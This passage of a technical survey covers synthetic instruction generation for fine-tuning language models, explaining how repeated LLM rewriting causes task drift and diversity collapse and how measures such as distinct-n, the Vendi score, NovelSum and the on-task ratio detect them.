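Repeated rewrites can make the combined dataset look more or less repetitive, depending on the number of seed tasks. With 100 seeds, the chance that two randomly chosen instructions share a subject rises from 1% to 24% in three hops. With two seeds, the chance falls from 50% to 37%, because the rewrites add "key metrics" as a third subject. It would climb towards 100% with more hops, but a developer who stopped after three and measured only variety would see an improvement.

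The 0.8 is invented, and a later section gives measured on-task ratios. Real instructions could also return to their old subject. If 5% of the drifted instructions returned in each hop, the on-task share would still fall towards 20%, where as many instructions return as leave.

### Why two sets can't move further apart

The overlap in the example is a case of a general result about Markov chains. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much a distribution *X* differs from another distribution *Y*:

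$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(X\,\|\,Y)=\sum_i X_i\log\frac{X_i}{Y_i}.$$

It is 0 if the two are identical. Geng and colleagues give a proof that applying the same step to both distributions can't increase it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(XP\,\|\,YP)\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(X\,\|\,Y).$$

The proof compares the two distributions over pairs of old and new texts. Each pair's transition probability is the same under both distributions, so it cancels and leaves the original divergence. But different old texts can become the same new text, and by the log-sum inequality, merging those pairs before the comparison never increases the divergence. For example, a "key metrics" instruction doesn't show whether it used to be about complaints or agendas, and no later rewrite can recover that.

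In the example above, the divergence is infinite at every hop because each set always contains a subject that never appears in the other, so the inequality holds trivially. The divergence is finite when both sets contain both subjects. If one set starts with 90% complaints and 10% agendas and the other with the reverse, the divergence starts at 0.8 ln 9, or 1.76, and falls by a fifth with every hop, reaching 0.90 after three.

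Even a generator that copied every instruction unchanged would satisfy this result, since the divergence would stay constant. The result also doesn't guarantee that all sets end up the same, which would require a chain with a single recurrent set and no regular cycling. Nor does it establish where the instructions go. They drift only if the attractors lie outside the target task, and experiments have to show whether they do.

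### What happens to text that models rewrite many times

Geng and colleagues took the first sentence of 150 documents from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news) and told four models to rephrase each sentence 50 times in succession while preserving its meaning. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, most chains soon began repeating one sentence or a short cycle of sentences. For example, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

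Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produced many more distinct sentences. Qwen kept alternating between the same two, but Llama-3.1-8B, without being asked to add anything, turned the five-word original into a 36-word sentence in which the prologue provides background information and lays "a solid foundation" for later events.

To check whether 50 steps were too few, the researchers ran GPT-4o-mini for 500. In the last 50 steps, 66% to 76% of the chains, depending on the collection, still produced at least one sentence new to that chain. The chains also kept repeating earlier sentences. Based on a model fitted to the chains, about ten recurring sentences would make up 62% to 74% of a chain's long-run output, although the chains hadn't yet stabilized.

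Repeated rewriting can raise or lower variety, depending on the model, the settings and the starting text. The starting text matters because a thousand copies of one sentence can't become less varied, while a thousand different sentences can if many of them share paraphrases.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found a more regular pattern over 15 rounds of paraphrasing, in which each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds before. For GPT-4o, versions two rounds apart had an average similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical wording. Switching at random between four prompts or alternating between four models didn't break the cycle. Raising the temperature broke it only when the output became nonsense. When the prompt included the previous version and asked for something different, the cycle lengthened from two rounds to three.

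The researchers argue that this happens because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so rewriting B back into A is always valid. They predicted the same pattern for other reversible tasks and found it in polishing, clarifying, translating and making text more formal.

### Less constrained requests pull harder

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 steps. Each chain used one of three requests: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. The last two invite new content, which makes this experiment closer to instruction generation. For each of six models, the researchers ran five chains per combination of text and request, and tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

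For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value at the start:

$$y_{50}=a+s\,y_0.$$

The prediction doesn't depend on the starting text if *s* is 0, and keeps the full difference between starting texts if *s* is 1. They called $1-s$ the strength of the attractor. Its position is $a/(1-s)$, the value at which the line predicts no further change.

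Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The same ordering held in a separate experiment that varied only how much freedom the request allowed. This pattern matters for Evol-Instruct's sixth prompt, which asks for a brand-new instruction and so is closer to taking inspiration than to rephrasing.

The definition counts any value of *s* between 0 and 1 as an attractor, however weak, and the four properties reveal little about subject matter. An attractor also isn't always harmful. The strongest was for toxicity, which quickly fell to nearly zero. But many properties changed much more over 50 steps than in the first step, so a developer can't judge a rewriting prompt by inspecting one round of its output.

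### Meaning gets lost along the way

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in content directly. Small models translated English documents into another language and back 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then split each result into individual claims and checked them against the original.

One news item began with a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrecked a passing car. When the item was repeatedly translated to and from Thai, the tenth version said that a bus was fined. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving compensation, and there had been an explosion. In the hundredth, a small car was compensated after colliding with a rock. Many of the individual changes would look minor, so a check that compares each version only with the one before it could pass most of them and still miss that the story had reversed.

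Translating through French preserved facts much better than translating through Thai. Facts also disappeared quickly in chains that went through four languages in each round and mixed two models; after ten rounds, the original text supported only about 5% of the claims. The models had seven to nine billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better. Rephrasing within English also lost facts over time, though more steadily.

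A tightly worded prompt and a low temperature both reduced drift. At a temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling. Together with the rephrasing results of Geng and colleagues, this suggests that low-temperature chains preserve more of the original content but soon repeat themselves, while high-temperature chains keep producing new text.

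Repetition and drift can also occur separately within one experiment. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, had two pretrained models without instruction tuning continue each other's text for 25 turns. Of 50 conversations, 35 became repetitive. Some of the other 15 moved far from the original subject, occasionally by switching to computer code or lists. Pretrained models may be unusually prone to this, since nobody has trained them to hold a conversation.

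### What counts as a loss depends on the task

A study of hospital records shows why any judgement about drift has to consider the target task. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had models rephrase clinical notes and then trained classifiers on the results. In one experiment, the model rephrased its own output for five rounds, and they trained new classifiers after each round.

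Predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days worked about as well after five rounds of rewriting as after one, but assigning diagnosis codes got gradually worse, sometimes by a large margin. Readmission depends on the patient's overall condition, which the rewrites preserved. Diagnosis coding requires choosing among about 8,000 codes, often based on a detail that appears once in a long note.

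The decline was gradual. The model that did the rephrasing never changed, and the original note limited how far the first version could stray. Rephrasing a note in chunks of about 150 words preserved more detail than rephrasing it whole. But the chunks lacked context, and the model filled some of the gaps with unsupported claims.

Repeated rewriting therefore left the notes adequate for one purpose but damaged them for another, so a developer who tested them only on readmission would have concluded that the rewriting was harmless.

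### From paraphrasing to instruction expansion

In most of these experiments, the model had to keep the meaning the same, so any change in meaning was an error, whereas Evol-Instruct requires changes. The experiments are good evidence that small errors accumulate and that a model doesn't reliably restore lost content by itself. But they can't show how fast instructions leave a task when the prompt requests something new, or which subjects the instructions drift towards.

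The two-round cycles probably don't carry over either. Adding a requirement isn't reversible, because the version without it is no longer a valid answer to the prompt. Developers also typically run three or four rounds, so the rate of drift in the first few matters more than the state a chain would reach after hundreds.

Requirements accumulate when rewrites expand an instruction. Five of Evol-Instruct's six prompts make an instruction harder, and the sixth replaces it entirely. None makes it simpler, so an unreasonable requirement will usually remain until the instruction is replaced. If each new requirement has a 90% chance of being one that a real user might make, only 66% of instructions will be free of unreasonable requirements after four additions.

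Requirements can also conflict, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of requirements. Four requirements form six pairs, and eight form 28. If each pair has an independent 2% chance of conflicting, the chance of at least one conflict is 11% with four requirements and 43% with eight.

The sixth prompt has a similar bias, because it requires an instruction rarer than the original. Using it once may add useful variety, but each further use requires making an already unusual instruction even rarer, which takes the dataset further from what most users want.

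The elimination rules in *WizardLM* don't correct for this drift. The rule that requires new information may make it worse, because it lets through rewrites that add pointless requirements and would probably eliminate one that sensibly removed a requirement.

A rewriting prompt can protect the original task. *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (2026) uses a prompt for programming tasks that requires any program satisfying the new instruction to also satisfy the old one, and allows the new instruction to add at most one structural constraint. If every rewrite follows these rules, a solution to the final instruction also solves the original task. But the rules still allow pointless constraints, and an impossible instruction meets the first rule automatically because no program satisfies it.

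### Faults in expanded instructions

In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. The prompt told it to list ways to make a problem harder, choose several, rewrite the problem, and then review the result for anything unreasonable. Another model examined the rewrites and found some that changed the core problem, added irrelevant details, contradicted the original set-up or involved unrealistic calculations. So asking the first model to check its own work didn't prevent these faults, though the paper doesn't report how often they occurred.

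The faulty problems don't seem to have ruined the data. A model fine-tuned on problems from this prompt scored 62.7% on GSM8K, compared with 56.9% for one trained on the original problems. The score rose to 64.4% after the researchers used a model to improve the prompt. In this case, where the test closely matched the original problems, the benefit of harder problems evidently outweighed the damage from faulty ones.

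*Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), by a team at Tencent, gives the most detailed list of faults. The team started with instructions from Alpaca and from real user conversations, and had a model add many kinds of requirements. A program could check some of these, such as word count, and a model judged the rest, such as tone. The team discarded every instruction whose response failed these checks, but seven kinds of fault remained.

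| Fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Problematic instruction | Requirements contradict each other or are impossible to meet |
| Poorly defined instruction | The main request gets lost when the model merges several requirements |
| Answer leakage | The instruction already contains the answer |
| Unsuitable content | The original user's request was sexual or violent |
| Wrong language | The response isn't in the language of the instruction |
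| Wrong length | Part of the response is too long or too short |
| Hallucination | The response makes things up in order to meet the requirements |

The team's examples of impossible requirements include a 5,000-word essay of at most 98 words, a reply in Chinese that contains the letter "q" five times, and an analysis of a text that the instruction doesn't include. Another instruction requires a very short answer in four sections.

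Conflicts arose even though the team checked for them in advance. The program that combined the verifiable requirements had a list of incompatible pairs, so it would not, for instance, combine a rule about how the first paragraph must start with a rule to wrap the whole reply in certain marks. Such a list works for fixed templates, but a model that writes requirements freely can produce conflicts that nobody has listed.

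An impossible requirement can also spoil the response. One user wanted four recent Nintendo Switch games about "twists and turns", in a table, with titles of at most 25 characters. The response met the format requirements by inventing four games.

After all the checks, the team kept about 13,000 instructions, less than 10% of those they had generated. The discarded instructions had not necessarily drifted, because many of the checks concern the response and the team chose a strict standard. The team also didn't report how many instructions each check removed or how often the judging model was wrong.

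Filtering by models also misses some faults. *VCIFBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow complex instructions about videos, put its instructions through several rounds of automatic filtering. A manual check afterward still found requests for events that didn't appear in the video, and requirements to use exact words that didn't exist in the language of the reply.

All seven faults in the Tencent catalogue concern whether an instruction and its response are valid, not whether anyone would want the requested result. One of the paper's sample instructions is to explain why pupils should learn to code, with a game as the final product. It also requires the word "digital", exactly four bullet points and a postscript, and forbids the word "game". A model can meet all of these requirements, but a teacher seems unlikely to set them.

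## How are repetition and drift measured?

A developer can measure repetition from the generated instructions alone, by checking how much they differ from one another. Drift depends on the target task, so the developer has to describe that task first. Several measures exist for each failure, but they often give conflicting results for the same dataset, and some popular ones fail to detect even extreme repetition.

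### Counting words and tasks

The simplest diversity measures count wording. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and distinct-n is the share of a dataset's n-grams that are different:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of }n\text{-grams}}.$$

"Sort the list by aisle" and "Group the list by aisle" each contain four two-word sequences. Three sequences occur in both instructions, so only five of the eight are distinct and distinct-2 is 5/8, or 0.625. Like ROUGE-L, distinct-n measures only wording, so a generator can raise it by paraphrasing the same request.

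The developer has to pool the n-grams of the whole dataset before counting them, as *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) does, because counting within each instruction can't reveal repetition between instructions. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested a measure that instead averages the share of different words within each training example. A dataset containing one example 10,000 times scored 0.887, while random samples of 10,000 different examples averaged 0.870.

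Counting verb-noun pairs such as "write" and "story", as in *Self-Instruct*, comes closer to counting tasks. One way to summarise the counts is the entropy of the pairs, where $p_i$ is the share of instructions with pair *i*:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

If the entropy $H$ of the verb-noun pairs is computed with natural logarithms, $e^H$ is an effective number of pairs. Two equally common pairs give 2, while a 90/10 split between them gives 1.38. The measure is crude, because "write a summary" counts as the same pair whether the text is a contract or a match report, and a parser can miss many instructions.

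A developer can also replace the verb-noun pairs with labels that matter for the task. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking synthetic test data for AI agents, calculates the entropy of attributes that the user chooses, such as the city and type of attraction in requests to a travel assistant. The result is easy to interpret, but it can't reveal repetition in attributes that nobody labeled.

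### Measuring distances between embeddings

Embedding measures don't need labels. Let $d_{ij}=1-\cos(e_i,e_j)$ be the cosine distance between the embeddings of instructions *i* and *j*. The most common measure is the mean over all pairs of *n* instructions:

$$D_{\text{mean}}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}.$$

The mean distance between pairs of examples can hardly change even when nearly all of a dataset is copies. Yang and colleagues built datasets of 10,000 examples by repeating 100 different examples 100 times each. The mean distance was 0.634, the same as for random samples of 10,000 examples. Each example had 99 copies among the other 9,999, so only about 1% of the pairs had a distance of zero.

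Nearest-neighbour distance uses only the closest other instruction:

$$D_{\text{NN}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{j\ne i}d_{ij}.$$

This measure has the opposite problem. The score is zero if every instruction has an exact copy, even when the instructions are otherwise varied. In the same experiments, 5,000 examples repeated twice scored 0.001, and so did 50 examples repeated 200 times.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They changed one property at a time and checked whether each measure ranked the sets in the correct order. The properties were the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how different the topics were. Nearest-neighbour distance had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the correct order, where 1 is perfect. The best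 measure, graph entropy, which treats the embeddings as a network, reached 0.88. Mean pairwise distance did much worse, and the researchers advise against using it.

Nearest-neighbour distance probably did well because sentences sampled from an encyclopedia include few exact duplicates. Developers can use this measure with more confidence if they remove duplicates first.

### Clusters and the Vendi score

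Another approach is to group nearby embeddings into clusters and count the clusters. The count depends on the clustering settings. In the Dynamic Context Evolution experiments, changing the minimum cluster size reversed the ranking of two methods. The count also doesn't reflect how many instructions each cluster contains.

Partition entropy avoids some of these problems. Yang and colleagues divided a large pool of examples into 1,000 clusters and calculated the entropy of each dataset's distribution over them. Their random samples had about the same entropy as a dataset spread equally over 890 clusters, while the sets of 100 repeated examples were equivalent to about 90 clusters. But sets of the examples farthest from all the others were also equivalent to about 90, even though models trained on them did well. Such examples can differ a lot from one another and still fall into few clusters.

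The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from measures of biodiversity, needs no clusters. It starts with a table *K* of the similarities between all pairs of *n* items, in which each item has a similarity of 1 with itself. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, the score is

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\left(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right).$$

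The eigenvalues add up to 1, and each is roughly the share of the dataset that lies in one independent direction. The formula treats these shares like the shares of species in a forest to give an effective number of different items. This number is 1 if all items are identical and *n* if every pair has a similarity of 0.

Two hypothetical datasets of 100 instructions each show how much this measure differs from a mean distance. The first has 50 copies each of two instructions, which have a similarity of 0 to each other. The second has 100 different instructions, and every pair has a similarity of 0.5.

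The 100 items form 4,950 pairs. In the dataset of copies, 2,500 pairs have a distance of 1 and the rest have a distance of 0, so the mean is 0.505. In the dataset of different instructions, the mean is 0.5. The dataset with two instructions therefore has a slightly higher mean than the one with 100.

For the copies, *K*/*n* has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and the rest are zero, so the Vendi score is $e^{\ln 2}=2$. For the different instructions, it has one eigenvalue of 0.505, which reflects what all the items share, and 99 eigenvalues of 0.005. The score is

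$$\exp\left(-0.505\ln 0.505-99\times 0.005\ln 0.005\right)\approx 19.$$

| Measure | 50 copies each of two instructions | 100 different instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.5 |
| Number of clusters | 2 | 1 or 100, depending on the settings |
| Vendi score | 2 | about 19 |

The score of 19 is well below 100 because every pair of instructions has a similarity of 0.5. That score is right only if a similarity of 0.5 means that two instructions really have something in common. Some embedding models give unrelated texts scores around 0.5.

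*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the measure to other orders, written *q*:

$$\text{Vendi}_q=\left(\sum_i\lambda_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

The original score is the limit as the order *q* approaches 1, and lower orders give more weight to rare items. Yang and colleagues used an order of 0.5. Their random samples scored about 33 times as high as their sets of 100 repeated examples, although both had the same mean distance.

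### NovelSum and the prediction of performance

Developers usually care about diversity because it might improve the fine-tuned model. Yang and colleagues therefore tested how well 11 existing diversity measures predicted performance, and designed a new one, NovelSum, to predict it better.

NovelSum adds up the novelty of each example, which is a weighted sum of its distances to the others:

$$\text{NovelSum}=\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i(j)}\right)^{\alpha}\sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\,d_{ij}.$$

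Here $\pi_i(j)$ is 1 if *j* is the nearest neighbour of *i*, 2 if it is the next nearest, and so on, so near neighbours count most. This weighting is a compromise between the mean distance, which can fail to reveal copies, and the nearest-neighbour distance, which depends only on the closest item. In the example with 100 items, with $\sigma$ left out and $\alpha$ set to 1, each item would contribute 0.70 in the dataset of copies and 2.59 in the dataset of different instructions.

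The factor $\sigma(x_j)$ is 1 divided by the total distance from example *j* to its ten nearest neighbours in the full pool of data. It gives distances more weight in crowded regions. The researchers include it because mathematics and code problems lie close together in embedding space, but small differences between them can matter a great deal. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.5.

The pool held about 396,000 examples from WizardLM, ShareGPT (conversations between people and ChatGPT) and UltraChat (another collection of chatbot conversations). The researchers drew most of their 53 datasets, each with 10,000 examples, from this pool. Some were random samples, some came from methods that select varied examples, and 24 contained deliberate copies. A few came from single sources, including Dolly, which a company's employees wrote, and Alpaca.

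They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each dataset and tested the resulting models on two general chat benchmarks, MT-bench and AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge. They then repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B and 25 datasets. The table gives the average of two correlations with performance, one based on scores (Pearson) and one on ranks (Spearman).

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
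| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Partition entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Vendi score (order 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Pairwise cosine distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Share of different words per example | −0.27 | −0.30 |

NovelSum clearly did best, but its correlation of 0.97 is probably higher than a developer should expect in practice. Nearly half of the LLaMA datasets contained deliberate copies, some with as few as one or ten different examples, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Most of the others were repeated runs of the same few selection methods, so there were far fewer than 53 independent comparisons. The correlation also depends on the settings, and with LLaMA it fell to 0.76 when $\beta$ was 1 and to 0.55 when $\alpha$ was 0, which gives every neighbour equal weight.

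The researchers also tested NovelSum more directly by using it to choose training data. LLaMA scored 6.47 on MT-bench and 78.1 on AlpacaEval after training on 10,000 examples chosen this way, compared with 6.18 and 75.5 for random samples from the same pool. This suggests that NovelSum measures something useful about general chat data, but the experiment provides no evidence about drift because the target was general conversation.

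Other experiments found a weaker relationship. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on sets of 10,000 examples that varied in diversity, after one model rewrote all the responses to even out their quality. None of the measures they calculated on the instructions correlated with performance above 0.42, while average response length had a correlation of 0.73.

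Part of the difficulty may be that embeddings mostly reflect subject matter. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposed G-Vendi, which replaces each example's embedding with a gradient, the direction in which training on that example would change a model's parameters. Two maths problems about different subjects can have very different embeddings but similar gradients if the same method solves both.

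G-Vendi applies the Vendi formula to gradients calculated with a small model of half a billion parameters, each compressed to 1,024 numbers. Across training sets of 100,000 maths problems, G-Vendi had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance on unfamiliar maths benchmarks. The correlation was 0.81 for the entropy of the reasoning skills that a language model identified in each problem. It was 0.75 for the ordinary Vendi score with a much larger embedding model, and also for mean embedding distance.

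They also built two datasets to compare the measures. One had many kinds of reasoning but few personas, which are descriptions of people that the generator uses to vary a problem's setting. The other had many personas but few kinds of reasoning. On samples of 10,000 problems, the ordinary Vendi score was higher for the dataset with many personas (24.5 versus 22.0). G-Vendi was higher for the one with varied reasoning (63.2 versus 51.9), and models trained on that dataset did much better on unfamiliar problems (54.8 versus 38.2). For reasoning tasks, an embedding score may therefore rise when a generator only changes the names and settings in the same problem.

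### What else changes a diversity score

The embedding model can change both the size of a score and the ranking of datasets. Yang and colleagues' random samples had a mean distance of 0.634 with LLaMA embeddings, but samples from the same pool had a mean distance of 0.230 with Qwen embeddings. A sample of Alpaca was more varied than one of WizardLM when measured with LLaMA embeddings (0.605 to 0.578), but less varied when measured with Qwen embeddings (0.189 to 0.211). Scores from different embedding models therefore can't be compared, and a small difference between datasets means little unless it holds across several models.

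Embedding size also limits the Vendi score. With cosine similarity, *K* can't have more non-zero eigenvalues than the embedding has dimensions. So an embedding with 384 dimensions, a common size for small models, can't produce a score above 384, even for 10,000 unrelated instructions.

Generated instructions often get longer, especially in Evol-Instruct, and longer texts tend to have lower distinct-n because they repeat more common words and phrases. Yang and colleagues found that short examples tended to be outliers in embedding space, so they removed those under 256 tokens. They also embedded only the first 256 tokens of each example. A cut-off like this keeps lengths comparable, but the embedding would not reflect any constraint after it.

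Length can also distort the link between varied wording and performance, since longer responses often train better models. When Li and colleagues restricted responses to about 500 tokens, more varied wording was still associated with better performance, so length didn't explain the whole effect in that case.

Dataset size affects most scores. As a dataset grows, distinct-n tends to fall because common phrases repeat, and nearest-neighbour distance falls because more examples occupy the same space. The Vendi score usually rises. In the experiment with personas, the Vendi score of the dataset with varied reasoning rose from 22.0 for samples of 10,000 problems to 30.8 for samples of 50,000. Measures that are sums, such as NovelSum, grow as examples are added.

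The easiest remedy is to draw several samples of equal size from each dataset and compare the average scores. An equally large sample of real instructions is a useful baseline, because a narrow task should have a low diversity score even when people write the instructions.

### The on-task ratio

Before measuring drift, the developer has to describe the target task in enough detail to settle borderline cases. For the shopping-list product, the description should specify whether a request to estimate ingredient costs is on task, and which constraints a user might add. Otherwise, two careful judges can disagree because they have different products in mind.

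The most direct measure is the on-task ratio, the share of generated instructions that fit the description. Usually a language model does the judging, since it can check thousands of instructions cheaply. It makes two kinds of mistake. If the true ratio is *r*, and the judge accepts a share *a* of on-task instructions and a share *b* of off-task ones, the measured ratio is

$$q=ar+b(1-r).$$

An imperfect judge makes drift look smaller than it is. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of on-task instructions and 20% of off-task ones. If the true on-task ratio falls from 90% to 60% over three hops, the measured ratio falls only from 87.5% to 65%.

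The developer can estimate *a* and *b* by having people label a sample that includes both accepted and rejected instructions, and then solve for the true ratio:

$$r=\frac{q-b}{a-b}.$$

This assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same across hops, which may not be true. Early drift often produces borderline cases, such as a shopping list with one strange requirement, and a judge may accept these more often than requests for a history of the dish. Checking the judge separately at each hop avoids the problem. If the same model generates and judges the instructions, it may also accept requirements that it tends to write itself.

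Skipping the judge and assuming that an instruction belongs to the task it was generated from can also mislead. Su and colleagues labelled each Wikipedia sentence with the topic of its article. One of them then read 750 of the sentences and found that about 18% weren't about that topic. For example, one sentence under "Prisons" was about where the inventor of a metal detector had studied.

### Human annotation

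People can judge instructions directly and record what went wrong. A useful taxonomy would separate at least four cases: the instruction changes the subject, keeps the subject but adds an irrelevant requirement, adds a requirement that no real user would make, or is impossible to follow. The last is a problem of validity rather than drift. Counts by category are more useful than a single ratio because the remedies differ. Changes of subject suggest that the generator needs the original task in its input, while unrealistic requirements suggest that the prompt calls for too many additions. A later section describes an annotation of 800 instructions for speech models.

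Annotation is slow, so samples are small. With 200 instructions and a measured ratio of 70%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, too wide to detect a small change between hops.

Annotators also disagree, and simple agreement can look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

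If two people each label 90% of instructions as on task, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A kappa this low probably means the description of the task needs to be clearer.

### Comparing generated instructions with real ones

If the developer has a sample of real user instructions, a program can compare it with the generated instructions without judging each one. The sample must be separate from the seed instructions. Otherwise, a generator that copies its seeds will appear to match real users.

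One option is a distance between the two distributions. The Fréchet distance summarises each set of embeddings by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where *r* stands for real and *g* for generated. It is zero if the means and covariances match. Two random samples of real instructions would also have some distance between them, so the developer should calculate that as a baseline.

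Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, fine-tuned models on short stories generated at seven levels of diversity. Some of the generated datasets had more distinct five-word sequences than the real stories, but every one of them produced worse models. The paper used KL divergence from the real data to explain this result. The divergence was 2.45 for the least varied set of stories and 3.02 for the most varied, compared with at most 0.011 for generated question-answer pairs. The generated stories also differed noticeably in length from the real ones, so the divergence may partly reflect length rather than content.

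Another option is to train a classifier to tell real instructions from generated ones. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}\sum_x\left|P(x)-Q(x)\right|\right),$$

where *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities of instruction *x* in the real and generated data. An accuracy of 50% on new examples means that the classifier can't tell them apart, and 100% means that the two sets don't overlap.

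High accuracy in telling generated instructions from real ones doesn't prove that the tasks have drifted. Real users make typing errors and leave sentences unfinished, while generators write tidy sentences, so a classifier could reach 99% accuracy even if the tasks in both sets were identical. Having a model rewrite both sets in the same style first would remove some of these cues. Low accuracy doesn't rule out drift either, because the classifier may be weak.

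Both of these methods produce a single number, which can't distinguish off-task instructions from missing ones. Wang and colleagues use separate scores for fidelity and coverage, called precision and recall. For each real instruction *x*, let $\rho_k(x)$ be the distance to its *k*-th nearest real neighbour. In the usual version, precision is the share of the *m* generated instructions *g* that lie within this distance of at least one real instruction:

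$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g}\mathbf{1}\left[\,d(g,x)\le\rho_k(x)\text{ for some real }x\,\right].$$

Precision is the share of generated instructions that lie close enough to a real one, and a low value suggests drift. Recall is the share of real instructions that lie close enough to a generated one. If recall is low, the generated set misses things real users ask for.

The researchers tested these scores by damaging a set of 225 conversations about tourist attractions. First, they deleted random words from the instructions and had a model fill the gaps. As they deleted more words, precision fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0, while recall stayed above 0.7 and the Vendi score rose. Then they replaced a growing share of the conversations with copies of a single one. Precision stayed near 1, but the Vendi score and the recall of the agents' final answers fell.

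The high recall after heavy deletion may be inflated. When generated instructions are scattered, their nearest neighbours are far away, so each one counts as covering a large area. Similarly, one unusual real instruction can inflate precision. Recall also doesn't measure frequency, so a dataset could cover every real request once and still consist mostly of variations on a single one.

### Why a plot of the embeddings is weak evidence

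Papers often show diversity or coverage with a two-dimensional plot. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP place each embedding on a plane, keeping neighbours together where possible. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025), for instance, notes that its dataset covers the largest area in such a plot, though it also reports Vendi scores.

A two-dimensional plot can't preserve all the distances between points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance apart, so no such plot could accurately show the 100 equally similar instructions in the earlier example. The layout also depends on the method's settings. A few outliers can make a dataset cover a larger area, and thousands of near-copies can appear as one dark spot.

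Su and colleagues tested a numerical version of this argument, the area of the smallest convex shape that encloses all the points in a UMAP plot, and it was the worst of the measures they compared. The plots in the story experiment were also misleading. The generated stories covered the region where the real ones lay and extended beyond it, which suggested that they would train better models, but they trained worse ones. Plots can help a developer find odd groups of instructions to read, but they are poor evidence that one dataset is more varied or more relevant than another. This caveat applies to Ada-Instruct, a method in a later section whose evidence includes such plots.

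### The problem with very strict filters

A dataset that consists of the seed instruction repeated 10,000 times has an on-task ratio of 100%. Any filter that measures relevance by closeness to the seeds will push a dataset toward this kind of repetition. If the seed is "Turn this recipe into a shopping list", a strict filter will keep "Convert this recipe to a shopping list" and may reject "Leave out the flour and eggs I already have", which a real user is more likely to need.

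Judging instructions against a written description of the task reduces this risk, since the description can cover requests that don't resemble any seed. The developer can also report the share of accepted instructions that nearly duplicate a seed, and compare diversity before and after filtering. If diversity falls sharply, someone should read the rejected instructions to see whether the filter removed off-task requests or unfamiliar ones that fit the task.

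### Using two measures together

Together, the on-task ratio and the Vendi score show whether a dataset has drifted, become repetitive, both, or neither. Each score counts as high or low relative to an equally sized sample of real instructions.

| Dataset | On-task ratio | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither failure | High | High |
| Diversity collapse only | High | Low |
| Task drift only | Low | High |
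| Both failures | Low | Low |

When the on-task ratio is low, the developer should also calculate the Vendi score for the on-task instructions alone, because off-task material can hide repetition among them. Suppose 80% of a dataset is on task, with a Vendi score of 10, and the other 20% is unrelated material with a score of 100. Using a rule that Friedman and Dieng prove for groups with nothing in common, the whole dataset scores about 26, more than twice the score of the part the developer can use.

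## What happened when one study measured both failures and then trained on the data?

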